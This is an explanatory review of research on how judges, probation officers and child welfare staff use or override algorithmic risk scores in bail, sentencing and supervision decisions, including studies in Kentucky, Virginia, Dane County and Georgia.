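By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the same outlet that judges were overriding the tool's findings. The overall release rate fell further, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Both trends are possible together if the defendants who still had to post bail faced larger amounts or were less able to pay.

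Some of the decline may have causes other than habit. The roughly 150-page law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That would have kept some of the easiest cases away from bail judges, so the release rate could have fallen even if judges had treated every type of case as before. Albright therefore removed those offences from the data. At the end of June 2013, Kentucky also stopped using the scoring formula that Albright studied, so judges in 2016 may not have been responding to the same scores.

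Albright's own estimate of the law's effect looks much larger. Among borderline defendants, the lenient recommendation by itself raised the rate of release without money bail by 30% to 40%, which Albright thinks may reflect judges' fear of blame. This is compatible with a high override rate because only about 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got such release. A 40% increase on 16% is about 6 percentage points, so most borderline defendants still had to post money.

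### Who got the benefit in Kentucky

Kentucky judges followed the lenient recommendation more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. In another draft of the Kentucky paper, Albright compared Black defendants (16% of cases) with white defendants (84%). Before the law, defendants in both groups with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way, although everyone compared had the same recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

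Black defendants also had higher risk scores, averaging 6.4 points compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because they had more missed court dates and more felony and violent convictions. If every judge had followed the software's recommendation, that difference would have made Black defendants 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of it arose from judges' use of discretion.

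These statewide figures do not establish that individual judges treated similar defendants differently. If judges in counties with more Black defendants paid less attention to the new law, the statewide gap would widen even if each judge treated all defendants alike. That would point to a different remedy, such as training or monitoring in particular courts. The cause makes little difference to a defendant who was treated more harshly than others with the same recommendation. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, makes the stronger claim that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

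### Virginia: the total stayed flat while sentences shifted

Virginia used its tool at sentencing. In the 1990s the state lengthened sentences for violent crime and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms. Worried about overcrowding, the legislature asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool that would identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. Judges across the state began using it in 2002. The tool applied to drug, larceny and fraud convictions, and only when the offender had no violent conviction and the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison.

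For these low-risk offenders the tool recommended "diversion", which meant probation or another community sanction instead of jail or prison, or a shorter jail term instead of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that after the tool was introduced, diversion among eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33% and incarceration rose from 81% to 82%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because a person who goes to jail instead of prison counts in both. If judges had followed every recommendation, diversion would have increased by up to a quarter.

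Total incarceration stayed flat, but who went to jail and for how long changed. In the abstract of their 2019 working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending declined, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also finds no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

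In another study of Virginia, researchers at Tulane University examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions and found that a recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, that likelihood rose by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and jail terms shortened by nearly a month on average. The total number behind bars could still have stayed the same if high-scoring offenders got heavier sentences.

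Tulane also reports that offenders were less likely to return to jail when judges followed the software's advice. This finding calls for more caution because judges may have followed the advice mostly for people who already looked likely to do well, such as those with a job waiting. Those people might not have returned to jail whatever sentence they received.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked at which offenders got sentences that differed from the tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status and employment all predicted sentences more lenient than the tool advised, while Black offenders got longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the racial difference may come from judges' bias against people outside their own group. It could also come from case details missing from the study's data, if those details differed by race.

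A sentencing judge can accept the software's forecast and still reject the sentence it recommends, for example when the offender is young. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often. But the judge also has to consider how much blame someone deserves, and many people would blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old for the same theft. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), full compliance with the tool would have mainly affected people under 23, raising their incarceration rate relative to everyone else's. A bail judge has less reason to make this exception, because the hearing concerns court attendance and public safety and the defendant has not been convicted.

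Full compliance would also have shortened sentences and put fewer people in jail or prison overall, but reoffending would have risen slightly. To estimate that increase, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The selective labels problem makes this assumption uncertain. If judges had correctly seen that the people they locked up were more dangerous than released people with the same score, the true increase would be larger than the estimate.

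*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes surveys in which Virginia's judges were quite divided about risk assessment, even though others had held up the state's tool as a national model. This division is consistent with the uneven sentencing data.

Stevenson and Doleac think how judges get and keep their jobs helps explain the weak results. Circuit judges in Kentucky run for election every eight years, and those in Virginia need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. New Jersey adopted a risk tool as part of a comprehensive bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. The governor appoints judges there, and both governors of the period supported the reform. The contrast is suggestive, but the reform included other changes, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the tool or the appointment system.

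### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia show how hard it is to measure a tool's effect by comparing the years before and after its adoption, and many other studies have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If 40% of people would go to jail without the tool, about 30% would with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, which seems to understate it. However, the quality of the evidence gives reason to doubt the finding, since more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

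A randomised trial avoids this difficulty, because chance determines which cases come with a score. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard statistician who later worked on the Utah experiment, ran one with colleagues in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues say they believe it was the first to test how risk scores affect real judges' decisions in criminal cases.

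A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff in the clerk's office then calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Judges received no printout for odd-numbered cases. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

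All the judge's files contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. The trial therefore tested what the PSA adds when the judge already has a fair amount of information.

The first analysis covered 1,891 people who came to court during the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up for each. It counted only each person's first hearing. The judge could release someone on a signed promise to return (a "signature bond") or require a cash deposit. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

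| Result | Without the PSA (943 people) | With the PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New offence | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent offence | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

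Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect that matters, and this is true for big changes in bail. With groups of this size, the result for signature bonds is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5, so an effect as large as the 13-point change in Kentucky would almost certainly have shown up. The trial is much less informative about violent offences. The data are compatible with a fall of 1 point or a rise of 3, and a 3-point rise would be serious because the base rate is only about 5%.

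The judge followed the recommendation in about 70% of the cases with a printout. Since the totals barely differed between the groups, the judge would probably have made most of those decisions anyway. The PSA may also have changed individual decisions in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out. The figures for men and women may reflect this. The share of women who had to post cash was 21% without the PSA and 16% with it, while the share of men was 26% without it and 28% with it. Imai and colleagues rightly treat this pattern as only suggestive, because the trial included just 400 women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

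A later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation alone. It counted a false positive when a person had to post cash but would not have offended on a signature bond, and a false negative when a person got a signature bond and then offended. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, giving the judge the PSA did not significantly change either error rate, and this held across race and gender.

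In Dane County, the recommendation on its own classified more people wrongly than the judge did and had a higher false positive rate. Following it strictly would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This weakens the view that overrides are the main obstacle to better decisions, since the judge's departures from the advice may have spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail.

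But the problem may be the county's framework for turning scores into recommendations. A framework that recommended cash bail less often would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. In the first analysis, Imai and colleagues had already similarly found that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless the county considered new crimes and missed court dates harmful enough to justify more false positives.

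The trial tested one tool in one county, and the judge was free to ignore the printout. In Kentucky, state law backed the recommendation, which may be why it changed bail decisions at first. Experiments with volunteers have produced results similar to the trial's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people who saw a tool's advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases.

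### Why judges say they ignore a tool

Court records can show that a judge departed from the recommendation, but they rarely give the reason. Pruss asked 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, about a tool the state had introduced in July 2020. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had changed their decision.

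The tool, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, scored a convicted person from 0 to 18 on the chance of a new conviction within three years, but, unusually, the judge never saw the score. If the risk was low or high, the words "Additional Information" appeared in a small box on the sentencing form. This was a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, a background investigation that might help the judge choose an alternative sentence. If the risk was typical, the box contained "NA". The state's sentencing commission had shown judges more detail in earlier versions but removed it after more than 100 public submissions, nearly all hostile.

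The most common complaint was that the result was not useful, and five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". The tool was meant to help judges decide whether to order a report, but they already had settled habits and did not want to change them. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

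Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. The training might not have helped much, since another judge was attending an online judicial education session while talking to Pruss.

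Judges raised objections to risk scoring in general later in the interviews, usually as secondary reasons. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Some thought that arrest patterns made the scores unfair to minorities, though others said that human judges are more biased than a tool. Experienced judges tended to say that the tool might help newer colleagues. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine volunteered that judges dislike being told what to do, though all nine considered themselves exceptions.

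Judges also had a practical objection. A pre-sentence report could take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a short sentence. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". The judge's reasoning seems sound on this point, since following the advice to order a report could have caused more detention than ignoring it for a defendant in custody on a minor charge.

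Pruss argues that the tool failed more because of how the state designed and introduced it than because of distrust of algorithms. The interviews support this. Most of the judges said they wanted more data, and a small majority favoured risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. But even the four strongest supporters of risk assessment found this tool of little use, and some preferred a more detailed one that their probation departments already used.

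Pruss's sample was small, as only 17% of the 86 judges she approached agreed to talk. She also says she has joined campaigns against such technology. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool probably know more about it than their colleagues, so the sample is likely to understate how many judges ignored it. The sentencing commission's data are consistent with her account, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool came into use.

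Her findings are harder to apply to bail because a pretrial recommendation concerns the decision the judge is about to make. In Kentucky, an officer also relayed it by phone, so the judge could hardly have missed it. Some Pennsylvania judges wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, and that request does apply to bail, since pretrial scores don't show what effect different bail decisions would have.

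## Do overrides lead to better or worse outcomes?

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 90% of judges did worse than the software. The people they released missed court or were arrested again more often than the same number of people chosen by the software's scores would have. The other 10% or so of judges did better. Evidence on other officials is more mixed. Overrides by probation officers usually made predictions less accurate, but a study of parole in Georgia linked stricter overrides to fewer new arrests. Child welfare staff in Pittsburgh's county often noticed when a faulty score was too low.

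Angelova and colleagues published their study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in its abstract and in the 2023 working paper. The more detailed figures below come from the working paper.

### Comparing judges with the software at the same release rate

A judge can have few failures by releasing few people. Suppose Judge A releases 95 of every 100 defendants and Judge B releases 75. Judge B will probably see fewer missed hearings and new arrests, even if she is no better at choosing whom to release.

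To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. For Judge B, they would rank all defendants by risk score and ask what would have happened if the court had released the 75% with the lowest scores. The measure is a subtraction:

difference = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate among the people with the lowest scores, at the same release rate)

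A positive difference means the judge's discretion made outcomes worse. A judge who uses a different cutoff from the software's, but still releases defendants in order of their risk scores, has a difference of zero however often she overrides. A judge can do better or worse than the software only if she ranks defendants' risk differently.

The design builds on earlier work, including *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. That paper showed that a machine-learning model could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. The newer study tests whether a judge's discretion improves decisions once the software has given its advice.

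### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Court records give the first rate in the subtraction but not the second, because they don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and the researchers used the court's rota for assigning judges to get around it.

The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges, who took turns in a court that sat day and night. Which judge a defendant got depended largely on the time and place of arrest. Within the same kind of shift and the same period, strict and lenient judges received similar defendants.

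If a judge had released all her defendants whom the software recommended releasing, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for all such defendants, because near-random assignment gave her a typical sample. On average, judges released 88% of this group, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They fitted a straight line to the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%.

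They repeated this at nine cut-offs. The strictest would release 69% of all defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 11.5%, compared with 14.7% if everyone were released. They then joined up the nine estimates to get a misconduct rate for the software at any judge's release rate.

### How the 62 judges did

The software recommended release for 84.5% of defendants at the cut-off the city used. The table applies the study's estimates to an invented group of 1,000 defendants, of whom 845 are released. The last row adds the average gap between judges and the software, 2.4 percentage points, to the software's rate.

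| How the court picks the 845 people | Misconduct rate | People who miss court or are arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk scores | 13.8% | About 117 |
| A lottery | 14.7% | About 124 |
| A judge with the average gap | 16.2% | About 137 |

The judge, the software and a lottery each leave 155 people in jail, but the judge's choices lead to about 20 more people committing misconduct than the software's and about 13 more than the lottery's.

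Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software and that 69% did worse than random release. These are percentages of judges, so they don't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes. A judge may correctly identify several dangerous defendants and still do worse than the software overall.

In the raw data, 76% of judges did worse than the software. The researchers then adjusted for luck, which matters most for judges with few cases. This raised the share to 90%, because the average judge did worse than the software and some of those who appeared to do better had probably been lucky. The adjustment assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, but a method without that assumption gave 92%.

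Luck does not explain all the variation between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the first to predict the second. Each additional point by which a judge's predicted misconduct rate exceeded the software's in the earlier half was associated with an average of 0.69 additional points in the later half.

Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Judges who did so more often did not clearly perform worse, so a court could not identify its weakest judges by counting overrides.

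When the researchers replaced the city's points table with a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to show reliably whether each judge did better or worse than the software. The researchers divided the 62 judges into 43 who very probably did worse and 19 others. The 19 probably include some who did not beat the software, since only an estimated 10% of the 62 truly did. Even so, people released by the 19 had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the software's on average, while the rate for the 43 was 3.5 points above it.

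Both groups overrode the software about equally often and at similar scores. They also responded similarly to the facts used in the scoring formula. For instance, both were considerably less likely to release someone already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not.

To find out where the difference came from, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the formula. Both imitations did slightly worse than the software, by 0.2 points for the 19 judges and 0.7 for the 43. The 19 did 1.7 points better than their imitation, while the 43 did 2.8 points worse than theirs. Something outside the formula, which the researchers conclude was mostly private information, helped the 19 and hurt the 43.

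The two groups of judges gave different weight to some facts in the pretrial reports. Among defendants with the same score and similar records, the 43 weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for the better judges. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number. Neither fact was much help in predicting misconduct. The better judges gave more weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which did help predict misconduct.

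The two groups also set different conditions. At the same risk score, the better judges were:

- 9.9 points less likely to set money bail
- 12.8 points more likely to order supervision by pretrial services
- 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment
- 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim

They ordered mental health treatment slightly more often as well, but that difference could be due to chance.

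These conditions make it harder to attribute the gap to predictive skill. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, a judge who orders more of them will have better results even if she chooses the same people to release. She would still deserve credit for those results, but a court could get some of the benefit by following the software's recommendations and ordering more treatment, without relying on anyone's ability to predict who is dangerous.

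Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail. The better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. They also reported giving less weight to race and gender, though this difference is uncertain with so few answers. In the court records, more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

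A judge's experience, party, law degree or past work as a prosecutor did not predict performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide fast without considering alternatives, but they did not test this.

Most judges may do badly partly because they rarely find out how their decisions turn out. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment by Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem in which volunteers predicting reoffending did much worse than COMPAS when the researchers did not tell them after each case whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

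Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. A court that tries this should also report the successes, because a judge who hears only about failures won't learn that most similar defendants caused no trouble.

### How well the result holds up

The comparison with the software is more robust than the comparison with a lottery. The share of judges who did worse than the software stayed between 87% and 98% when the researchers used a curved line instead of a straight one, when they dropped the adjustment for shifts, and when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At the lower scores, at least one judge had usually released everyone, so the estimates required little guesswork.

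The study's claim that most judges are "no better than random" may be true, but the data don't firmly establish it. The main estimate is that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. That share ranged from 41% without the adjustment for shifts to 92% with the curved line.

The study's estimate of misconduct gives another reason to doubt the lottery. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 828, and about 132 of those (16%) committed misconduct. According to the estimate, releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 people committing misconduct, so the 172 people in jail would have added only 15, a rate of about 9%. That is hard to believe, because about two in five of those in jail had a recommendation to detain, and released defendants with that recommendation had a misconduct rate of 29%.

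The 9% figure is very sensitive to the 14.7% estimate for all defendants. Raising that estimate by one percentage point, which is within its margin of error, would raise the rate for the people in jail by almost six points. The average judge would then do about as well as a lottery.

The same arithmetic applies to the study's suggestion that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than its judges achieved. But the number of people committing misconduct would rise from 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants. The researchers estimate the benefit of releasing everyone at about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. They estimate that releasing the same number of people as now, but choosing them by score, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year, a benefit they value at $2.8 million. On these figures, the judges' decisions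 mainly harmed people who were jailed unnecessarily.

#### Money bail

Of the 3,142 people released despite a recommendation to detain, 82% had to post money bail. The study counts all 3,142 releases as lenient overrides, but some of the judges who set bail may have hoped that the defendant would be unable to pay and would stay in jail.

When a judge sets money bail, whether the defendant goes free depends partly on their savings. A court that releases anyone who can find $1,000 will sort people badly by risk even if the judge predicts risk very well. Money bail may therefore explain part of the judges' poor performance. Consistent with this, the weaker judges used money bail more and did particularly badly when they used it. But they also had higher misconduct rates among people they released without it, so money bail is not the whole explanation.

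#### Arrest as a measure of crime

The study measures new crime by new arrests, as nearly all research on these tools does. But police never catch some offenders, and they arrest some innocent people. If two men deal drugs and officers patrol only one man's street, he is more likely to be arrested again. Software built on arrest data may correctly predict that arrest, and a judge who treats the two men alike because they are equally likely to offend will look less accurate than the software.

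*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy, is a value judgement. That is a fair objection to claims that the software simply makes better decisions. Even so, when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, where police have the least choice about whom to arrest, 94% of judges did worse than the software.

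#### Other aims

A judge may have reasons to release someone that are unrelated to risk, such as a job or a sick child. The law in this city does not allow bail judges to weigh such reasons separately from the risk of misconduct, so their decisions suit this test better than sentencing decisions would. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers gave each kind a cost in dollars, with an assault counting for more than a missed hearing. By this measure, 91% of judges did worse than the software, almost the same share as before.

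The results for separate groups of cases are less even.

| Cases or outcome counted | Judges who did worse than the software | Judges who did worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges | 78% | 14% |
| Lesser charges | 80% | 80% |

In felony cases, most judges did better than random, though still worse than the software. They did much worse on minor charges. Judges may look harder at serious cases, or the reports on those cases may contain more useful detail. The finding that judges were worse than random should not be applied to felony cases, which are the ones where the public is most likely to blame a judge for a release.

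#### One city

The judges in this city decided with almost no contribution from lawyers. The software also had an advantage because the city had developed it for its own defendants and updated it several times. In a court where the judge hears both sides and the tool was built somewhere else, private information might be more useful and the score less so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that 62 judges is a small sample for working out why some judges are better than others.

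### Why the Dane County trial seems to disagree

In the Dane County trial, the judge classified defendants more accurately than the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations did on their own. The mid-Atlantic study made a different comparison, so its seemingly opposite result does not necessarily contradict this one.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the Dane County analysis, reports that the judge required cash bail from 238 people in the 943 cases without a printout. The tool's recommendations, which the judge did not see, would have required it from 344. The tool therefore had many more chances to require cash from someone who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues would instead have tested whether the 238 people with the highest scores were riskier than the 238 the judge chose. The tool could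 have done better than the judge on that test even if it did worse when all 344 recommendations were counted.

The Dane County study's method of counting errors made this matter more. It gave an unnecessary cash bail requirement the same weight as a release that ended in an offence. About 5% of people in the trial were accused of a new violent offence, so by this measure a court that never required cash bail would have been wrong about only those people. Recommending cash bail for more than a third of defendants was bound to score badly.

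The people also differed, as did the information, since the Dane County judge sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. A single skilled judge, like the better ones in the mid-Atlantic city, could have beaten the tool even if most judges would not. The Dane County judge was also choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, not between detention and release.

The Dane County result is still useful to a court considering making its software's recommendations binding, because the court would adopt the cut-offs along with the scores. In Dane County, the cut-offs produced recommendations much harsher than the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judge too. They ran that test in 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

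### Probation and parole officers

Probation officers also use risk scores, mainly to decide how closely to supervise someone. The person lives in the community whatever the officer decides, so researchers can see what happens after every decision. But supervision may change how the person behaves.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. The federal tool scores 15 factors and puts each person into one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upwards, and the new levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones.

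Overrides for people convicted of sex offences show how this happened. Federal policy allows officers to raise the supervision level for this group, and 12,321 of the 27,480 overrides were of this kind. Many of these people moved into the strictest levels, but only 13.6% of them had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Moving people who are less likely to be rearrested to the top of a scale makes it worse at predicting arrests.

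This is a poor test of individual judgement, because more than half of the overrides followed a policy about a type of case. The policy may also have a good reason behind it. An officer might watch someone closely because a new offence would be terrible, even if it is unlikely, and a count of arrests for any crime doesn't show how serious the offences were. But officers made another 13,228 changes at their own discretion, with written reasons and a supervisor's approval. Of those people, 15% had a new arrest, which is also below the average, though more than half of them had started at the lowest risk level.

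An earlier federal study described by Cohen and colleagues made a more direct comparison. It found that people whose risk level an officer had changed were rearrested at about the same rate as others who started at the same level. This suggests that the officers' changes added no useful information about risk.

Studies in Canada reached similar conclusions. In one, by Guay and Parent, officers lowered the risk level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and predictions for those people still got worse. So excessive caution isn't the only problem. In Ohio, where staff changed the level for 7% of young offenders, accuracy fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

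*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a paper on parole in Georgia, is more favourable to overrides. It covers 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. The recommended level was standard for scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 or 10. Powell worked for the state department that supervises parolees. The paper is dated October 2023 and appeared on the Justice Speakers Institute website in March 2026.

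| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision (harsh override) | 1,254 | 55% |
| Lighter supervision (lenient override) | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for various differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell found that harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides made no clear difference to rearrest. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from closer supervision, and can relax it for others without increasing crime.

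The data don't fully support the first conclusion. Assamidanov and Powell say that Georgia assigned parole officers at random, but their main analysis compares people who got an override with people who did not, and officers chose whom to override. They argue that officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit should be larger than their estimate. Their own figures cast doubt on this. People with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence, but they were also older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug crimes. Such people might well have had fewer new arrests under any level of supervision.

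The result for lenient overrides has the same weakness but is more useful. People who received these overrides had longer arrest records than those for whom officers followed the recommendation, yet they were rearrested at almost the same rate under lighter supervision. Some of the stricter supervision that the software recommended may have achieved little.

The Georgia and federal studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an officer uses an override to move a man to stricter supervision, and police never arrest him again. In the federal study, his case counts against the override because the officer rated him as high-risk and he did not reoffend. In the Georgia study, it counts in favour of the override because supervision may have kept him out of trouble. Either reading could be right, and neither study can be used to determine which. The same problem arises when bail judges order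 treatment or check-ins.

### When the score itself is wrong

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data as one reason to let people override software. A San Francisco judge released Lamonte Mims after such an error and did not correct for it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County handled faulty scores better.

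When someone phones the county to report that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to order an investigation. From August 2016, the worker also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The screen labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. Workers had used those scores in real decisions without being told which ones were wrong.

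De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing risk that the software had missed. Among cases displaying a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Some cases should have had the mandatory label but showed a score that was far too low. Workers investigated these about as often as cases that were correctly labelled mandatory.

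The workers took some account of the software. After it arrived, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the total number stayed about the same. They also had information that many bail judges lack, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information when the software had made an error. All of them had learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started later would do as well.

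The study shows that people can catch a faulty score, although the workers still investigated most of the families that had the mandatory label by mistake. Catching a faulty score is also easier than improving on a sound one. The main measure was whether the workers' decisions matched the score the software should have given. Visits to the families provide some further evidence. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. But an offer of services is another official's judgement, and it does not establish what would have happened to the child.

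Judges may be better at catching recommendations that are too harsh than ones that are too lenient. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount a recommendation that was mistakenly harsh, but in violent cases they were more likely to follow one that was mistakenly lenient. If bail judges behave the same way, they will often miss the kind of error that occurred in the Mims case.

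The staff who fill in the tool can also affect the score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override the recommendation by giving written reasons. Many interviewees also described informal ways of shifting a score, some of which leave no record. For example, one item on Virginia's tool is whether the defendant has a job, and officers are trained to use a threshold of 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was on the books as long as it filled the person's time. A stricter officer could give the same defendant a higher score.

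Some defendants reach court without a risk score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused one, to avoid having to arrange it. A public defender told Riley that the court then holds the missing interview against the defendant. Researchers who compare judges with "the software" there are partly comparing them with pretrial officers and jail staff. If an informal change isn't recorded, nobody can check whether it made the outcome better or worse.

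## Does following the software protect a judge from blame?

Judges in Kentucky behaved as if following a recommendation would protect them. When the state began recommending release without money bail, they ordered it more often, even for plainly low-risk defendants. But there is little experimental evidence that the public blames a judge less for following software. Going against software seems riskier for doctors, at least when mock jurors judge them.

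### Why strictness is the safer choice

Only a release can lead to a visible mistake, so the press is unlikely to report that a judge jailed someone needlessly. McKay points out that lenders face the same imbalance, because an unpaid loan is an obvious mistake but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Needless detention has little effect on the judge, but it harms defendants. They lose their jobs, and they are more likely to be convicted because people in jail plead guilty more often.

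Albright built this imbalance into a model of how a judge sets bail. The judge compares two expected costs, both of them damage to the judge's own reputation:

- cost of leniency = chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a visible failure
- cost of strictness = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

The judge chooses the option with the smaller downside. Being strict still has a downside, because nobody can show whether it was right or wrong.

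To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and jailing someone carries a penalty of 20 for the judge. The expected penalty for setting money bail is then 10. If a visible failure carries a penalty of 50, the judge will be lenient as long as the chance of misconduct is below 20%, because the expected penalty for leniency is then below 10.

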